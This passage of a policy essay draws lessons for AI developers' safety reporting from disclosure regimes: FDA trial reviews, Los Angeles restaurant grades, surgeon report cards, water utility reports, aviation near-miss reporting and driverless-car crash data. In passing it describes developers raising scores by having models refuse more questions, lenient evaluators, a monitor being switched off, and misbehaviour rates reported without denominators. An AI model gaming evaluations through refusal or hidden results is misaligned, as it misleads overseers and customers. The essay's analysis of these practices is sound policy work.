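Turner and colleagues were able to do their study only because they could get the FDA's reviews. The agency had put the newer ones on its website, and other colleagues had obtained the older ones under the Freedom of Information Act. Such requests can return incomplete data. According to *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits*, which also relied on one, the FDA left out the average change in patients' symptoms for nine trials that had failed to show a benefit. The researchers found the figures for four of these trials on a drug company's website.

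California's SB 53 prevents outsiders from making the same comparison with developers' incident reports and summaries of internal risk, so they could not use it to find out whether developers were publishing a rosier picture than the one they gave the state. Even with access, outsiders would have less to compare, because the FDA receives raw data from trials whose methods it saw beforehand, while California receives only the developer's summary.

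### Restaurants in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. Within a month the county voted to put hygiene grades in restaurant windows. Inspectors already scored every restaurant out of 100. From 16 January 1998 they also issued a card showing an A for 90 or more, a B for 80 to 89, a C for 70 to 79, or the score itself if it was below 70.

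Cities in Los Angeles County could decide whether to make restaurants display the card, and some took months to require it. Until then, their restaurants received the same card but could choose whether to display it. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) used this delay to compare mandatory with voluntary disclosure.

| | Display mandatory | Display voluntary |
|---|---|---|
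| Change in average inspection score | +5.3% | +3.9% |
| Change in revenue for a restaurant with an A | +5.7% | +3.3% |
| Change in hospital admissions for food-borne illness | −20% | −13% |

Before restaurants displayed hygiene grade cards, their revenue did not change with their hygiene scores. Once display was mandatory, revenue rose 0.7% at restaurants with a B and fell about 1% at those with a C. Customers evidently cared about hygiene but had lacked a way to judge it.

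The unravelling argument holds that firms will disclose without being forced. Jin and Leslie advised against reading the similar scores in the two columns as support for it, because restaurants in the voluntary cities may have been preparing for a rule they expected soon. The revenue figures count against the argument. Where display was voluntary, restaurants with a B or a C did not do significantly worse than those with an A. Many customers seem to have assumed that a restaurant without a card was still waiting for its inspection, so a mediocre restaurant could pass as uninspected by not displaying its card. An AI developer can conceal a bad result in the same way whenever outsiders don't know which tests it has run.

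The study became influential because it found that illness fell. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world later adopted restaurant grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reports that someone cited this finding in 61% of the debates it identified.

Ho and colleagues concluded that this finding does not hold up. The original study used hospital records from 1995 to 1999. They used records going back to 1983 and found that Southern California had suffered the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history, which peaked in 1994. Admissions in Los Angeles were already falling before the first card went up. When they applied the original method to the neighbouring counties, which had not changed their grading policies, they found the same apparent effect.

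In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended the conclusion that illness had fallen relative to the rest of California. They accepted that the fall was insignificant compared with the rest of Southern California, and suggested that the cards might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. In *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) found this hard to believe, because the benefit would have had to spread across ten counties and 55,000 square miles within three months, before inspectors had visited many of the restaurants in Los Angeles. They thought a single large egg ranch was a more likely explanation. It had sold about 4.5 million eggs in six months, and its eggs were pasteurised after the outbreak.

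The critics have the stronger argument, and the 20% figure should no longer be used as evidence for disclosure. Grades may still affect health. Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018) describes a later study in which the city's salmonella rate fell by 5.3% a year relative to the rest of New York state after grading began. But this comparison is open to the same kind of objection, since something else may have changed in the city.

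Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue. But higher scores do not necessarily mean cleaner kitchens. After the cards were introduced, an unusual number of restaurants scored exactly 90, and Jin and Leslie thought the most likely reason was that inspectors were overlooking a violation to keep a restaurant from getting a B.

Los Angeles restaurant inspectors were still lenient from 2014 to 2016, according to *Mandatory disclosure, letter-grade systems, and corruption* (Makofske, 2020). The paper examined 11 violations for which inspectors could deduct either two or four points. Restaurants on the edge of a higher grade were 28–40% more likely to get the smaller deduction, even compared with cleaner restaurants. In inspections where this choice could decide the grade, leniency probably raised it 27% of the time. The inspectors worked for the county and had no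 stake in the restaurants. An AI evaluator that depends on a developer to invite it back would be under more pressure to be lenient when a model scores just over a danger threshold.

### Surgeons who avoided the sickest patients

In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for heart bypass surgery, and it added rates for individual surgeons in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. Both states adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were, because a surgeon who takes the hardest cases will lose more patients.

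The adjustment could include only what the state's database recorded. A surgeon who examines a patient knows more than that, and can turn away someone who seems sicker than the records show. In one survey, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

Early studies of New York's report cards found dramatic improvements in care, but they looked only at patients who had the operation, and a hospital can improve that group's survival by changing which patients it operates on. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2002) instead followed elderly people admitted with a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery, because hospitals cannot choose who is in that group. It compared New York and Pennsylvania with other states from 1987 to 1994, and used hospital spending on patients in the previous year to estimate how ill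 they had been.

By this measure, bypass patients in the two states became 2–5% healthier relative to those elsewhere, while heart attack patients did not. Healthier patients accounted for the whole increase in operations but gained no significant health benefit from it. Among heart attack patients who had been in hospital in the previous year, readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points. Costs also rose.

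One benefit was that sicker patients became more likely to go to teaching hospitals, which may have been better able to treat them. Dranove and colleagues still concluded that the report cards had done more harm than good, at least in the short run. Their data end only a few years after publication began, so they could not see whether low-quality hospitals eventually improved.

AI developers can improve a published score by making their models refuse more questions, much as surgeons can by declining difficult patients. In OpenAI's 2025 tests, the Claude models made fewer things up than two of OpenAI's own models but refused far more questions. If customers ranked models only by the number of false answers, refusing more often could raise a model's rank. The remedy is also similar. Testers need to report what happened on every question, including the ones the model refused, and someone other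 than the developer should choose the questions.

### Water utilities that customers could not leave

Disclosure had its best results in an industry whose customers had almost no choice of supplier. In 1996 Congress required American water utilities to give customers a yearly report on water quality, listing any violation of federal standards and explaining the possible health effects. The first reports covered 1998. The smallest utilities only had to provide the report on request, those with more than 500 customers had to publish it, for example in a local newspaper, and those with 10,000 or more had to mail it to every customer.

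*The impacts of the "right to know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) studied 517 water utilities in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. Total violations fell by 30–44% at the larger utilities, which had to mail their reports to customers. The Transparency Policy Project reports that severe health violations fell by 40–57%.

Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2022), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, repeated the analysis for the whole country and found that violations of health standards fell by about a third. The improvement lasted for at least the four years they could observe. It came with the requirement to report in any form, and there was only weak evidence that mailing the report reduced violations more than printing it in a newspaper.

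Customers could hardly have forced this by taking their business elsewhere, since nearly every utility is a local monopoly. Baker and colleagues estimate that a household that drank only bottled water would buy just 3% or so less water from its utility. Political pressure was possible, but utilities responded no more strongly in richer areas or in areas with a particular political leaning. The researchers therefore think the most likely explanation is that managers discovered problems in their own systems while compiling the report, then fixed them permanently.

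They also checked whether utilities were using a trick like the surgeons'. A utility can kill more bacteria by adding more disinfectant, but this produces chemicals that may cause cancer, and customers probably worry more about bacteria. Utilities did not seem to be avoiding bacteria violations by committing chemical ones. They could still have been choosing when and where to take samples to get better results, as some in Massachusetts had done in the past, but checking that would have meant collecting paper files for more than 46,000 utilities.

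It is also hard to be sure how much of the national fall was due to the reports, because the reporting rules took effect for every utility in the same year and the same law made other changes.

The water utility case is encouraging for AI because readers of a system card, like water customers, often can't act on what they read. If having to write a report makes managers notice problems, the report could do some good even if few customers read it. But a water utility tests its water against a legal limit and usually knows how to get back under it. No law sets a maximum score on tests of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, and a developer may not know how to remove that ability without damaging the model.

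### Confidential reports in aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach procedure and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by setting up a system for reporting near misses. Pilots had reason not to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over handling the reports in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can use its Aviation Safety Reporting System.

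NASA removes names and other identifying details before a report enters its database, and returns the part of the form with the reporter's name as proof of filing. FAA rules bar the agency from using the reports for enforcement, except where they concern an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of an unintentional violation in another way, it will also generally waive the fine or suspension for someone who reported it to NASA within ten days and had no violation in the previous five years.

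NASA publishes anonymised aviation safety reports in a searchable database and discusses some of them in a monthly newsletter. The public can read in detail about a confusing runway sign or a misread instrument without learning which pilot made the mistake. When a report describes an urgent hazard, NASA also alerts the FAA and others who can fix it. Readers can't tell from the database how common a problem is, because people choose whether to report and NASA does not verify most of what they write.

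This is the strongest precedent for candour without public attribution, but it supports a narrower policy than people usually cite it for, because it protects individual reporters, not airlines. An AI equivalent would let an engineer tell a neutral body that a monitor had been switched off, without the employer learning who reported it. After OpenAI's dismissals, staff might value that confidentiality more than immunity from a regulator.

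Aviation accidents are treated differently from near misses. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and publishes reports that name the airline and the aircraft. A developer that wanted to follow the aviation model after an event like the attack on Hugging Face would have to accept a public investigation.

Anonymity would be harder to preserve in AI than in aviation. Thousands of flights could match the description of a near miss, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a detailed account of an odd failure could identify the company and perhaps the team.

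### Driverless cars and the missing mileage

Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. Companies originally had to report serious crashes within a day. An amendment in June 2025 extended that deadline to five days and let companies report less serious crashes monthly.

NHTSA publishes the crash reports, so a company cannot choose to release only those about crashes that other drivers caused. The company can ask the agency to withhold the written account of the crash, the software version, and whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for. Tesla has often withheld the written accounts, which leaves readers with a date, a place and a few categories.

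NHTSA's data do not include how far each company's cars drove, which is the bigger gap. Suppose one company reports 40 crashes in 10 million miles and another reports 10 crashes in one million. The second looks four times safer in NHTSA's list, but its cars crash two and a half times as often per mile.

Some companies publish the mileage themselves. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, also compares its crash rates with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. In 2025 its researchers reported that over 56.7 million miles, its taxis had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than estimated for human drivers. Outsiders can check Waymo's crashes against NHTSA's list, but they still have to judge whether the estimate for human drivers is fair.

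Tesla's voluntary reports show how a poorly chosen comparison can mislead. For years the company compared the crash rate of cars using its Autopilot system, which people use mainly on motorways, with an average for all American driving. Motorways have fewer crashes per mile with or without Autopilot, so the comparison exaggerated any benefit Autopilot had.

Mandatory reports can mislead too. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator. Because the reports were mandatory, NHTSA could penalize the omission, and in 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million. A company usually faces no such risk when it leaves an embarrassing detail out of a voluntary blog post.

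AI incident reporting would need both parts of this system. Anthropic's summary for Mythos 5.1 gave a rate of misbehaviour without the number of completions, while NHTSA gives the number of crashes without the number of miles driven. Readers can miss a serious problem if they have only one of these figures. AI incidents are also easier to conceal than crashes, which usually leave a damaged car, a witness or a police report.

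### When disclosure changed what firms did

Simple measures helped. Diners could understand an A at a glance, and a violation of a drinking water standard needed little interpretation. But simplicity also caused a problem in Los Angeles, where a single point could decide the letter grade and inspectors inflated scores to provide it. Makofske notes that inspectors would have had much less incentive to do this if the numerical score had been posted. This is another argument for publishing an AI test's score and margin of error beside the verdict.

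A simple grade also works only if readers want roughly the same thing. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005), Leslie doubted that the Los Angeles result would carry over to health insurers, because some people want the cheapest plan and others want the best care at any price. He also expected insurers to try to meet the grading criteria even where the criteria suited them badly. AI customers are at least as divided, for example over how much hacking ability they want a model to have.

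Somebody also has to be able to act on the result. Restaurant customers could eat elsewhere. In the water industry, it was probably the utility's own managers who acted, so public disclosure can work without a competitive market if the firm knows what to repair. The people most exposed to a catastrophic misuse of AI can't protect themselves by switching providers or repair the system themselves, so they depend on the developer, its large customers or a government to act for them.

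Resistance to manipulation may matter most, because a measure that firms can game can make things worse, as it did for heart patients. The FDA's record was more reliable than the journals because companies had committed to a method before they knew the result. AI developers usually choose the test, run it and decide how to describe it, which gives them more control than the surgeons had.

By these standards, safeguard tests are the most promising AI results to publish. An outside group can run the same attacks on every released model and report the share that succeed, as Gray Swan does for prompt injection. A customer can then choose a different model, and the developer can strengthen its filters. Tests of dangerous capabilities in unreleased models meet none of the conditions well. They need expert interpretation, the people at risk cannot respond, and the developer controls the evidence.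 The FDA's arrangement suits those results better than the practice of posting grades in restaurant windows. Companies would register each test and its method in advance, an official body would receive the full data, and outsiders would have a right to see its reviews.
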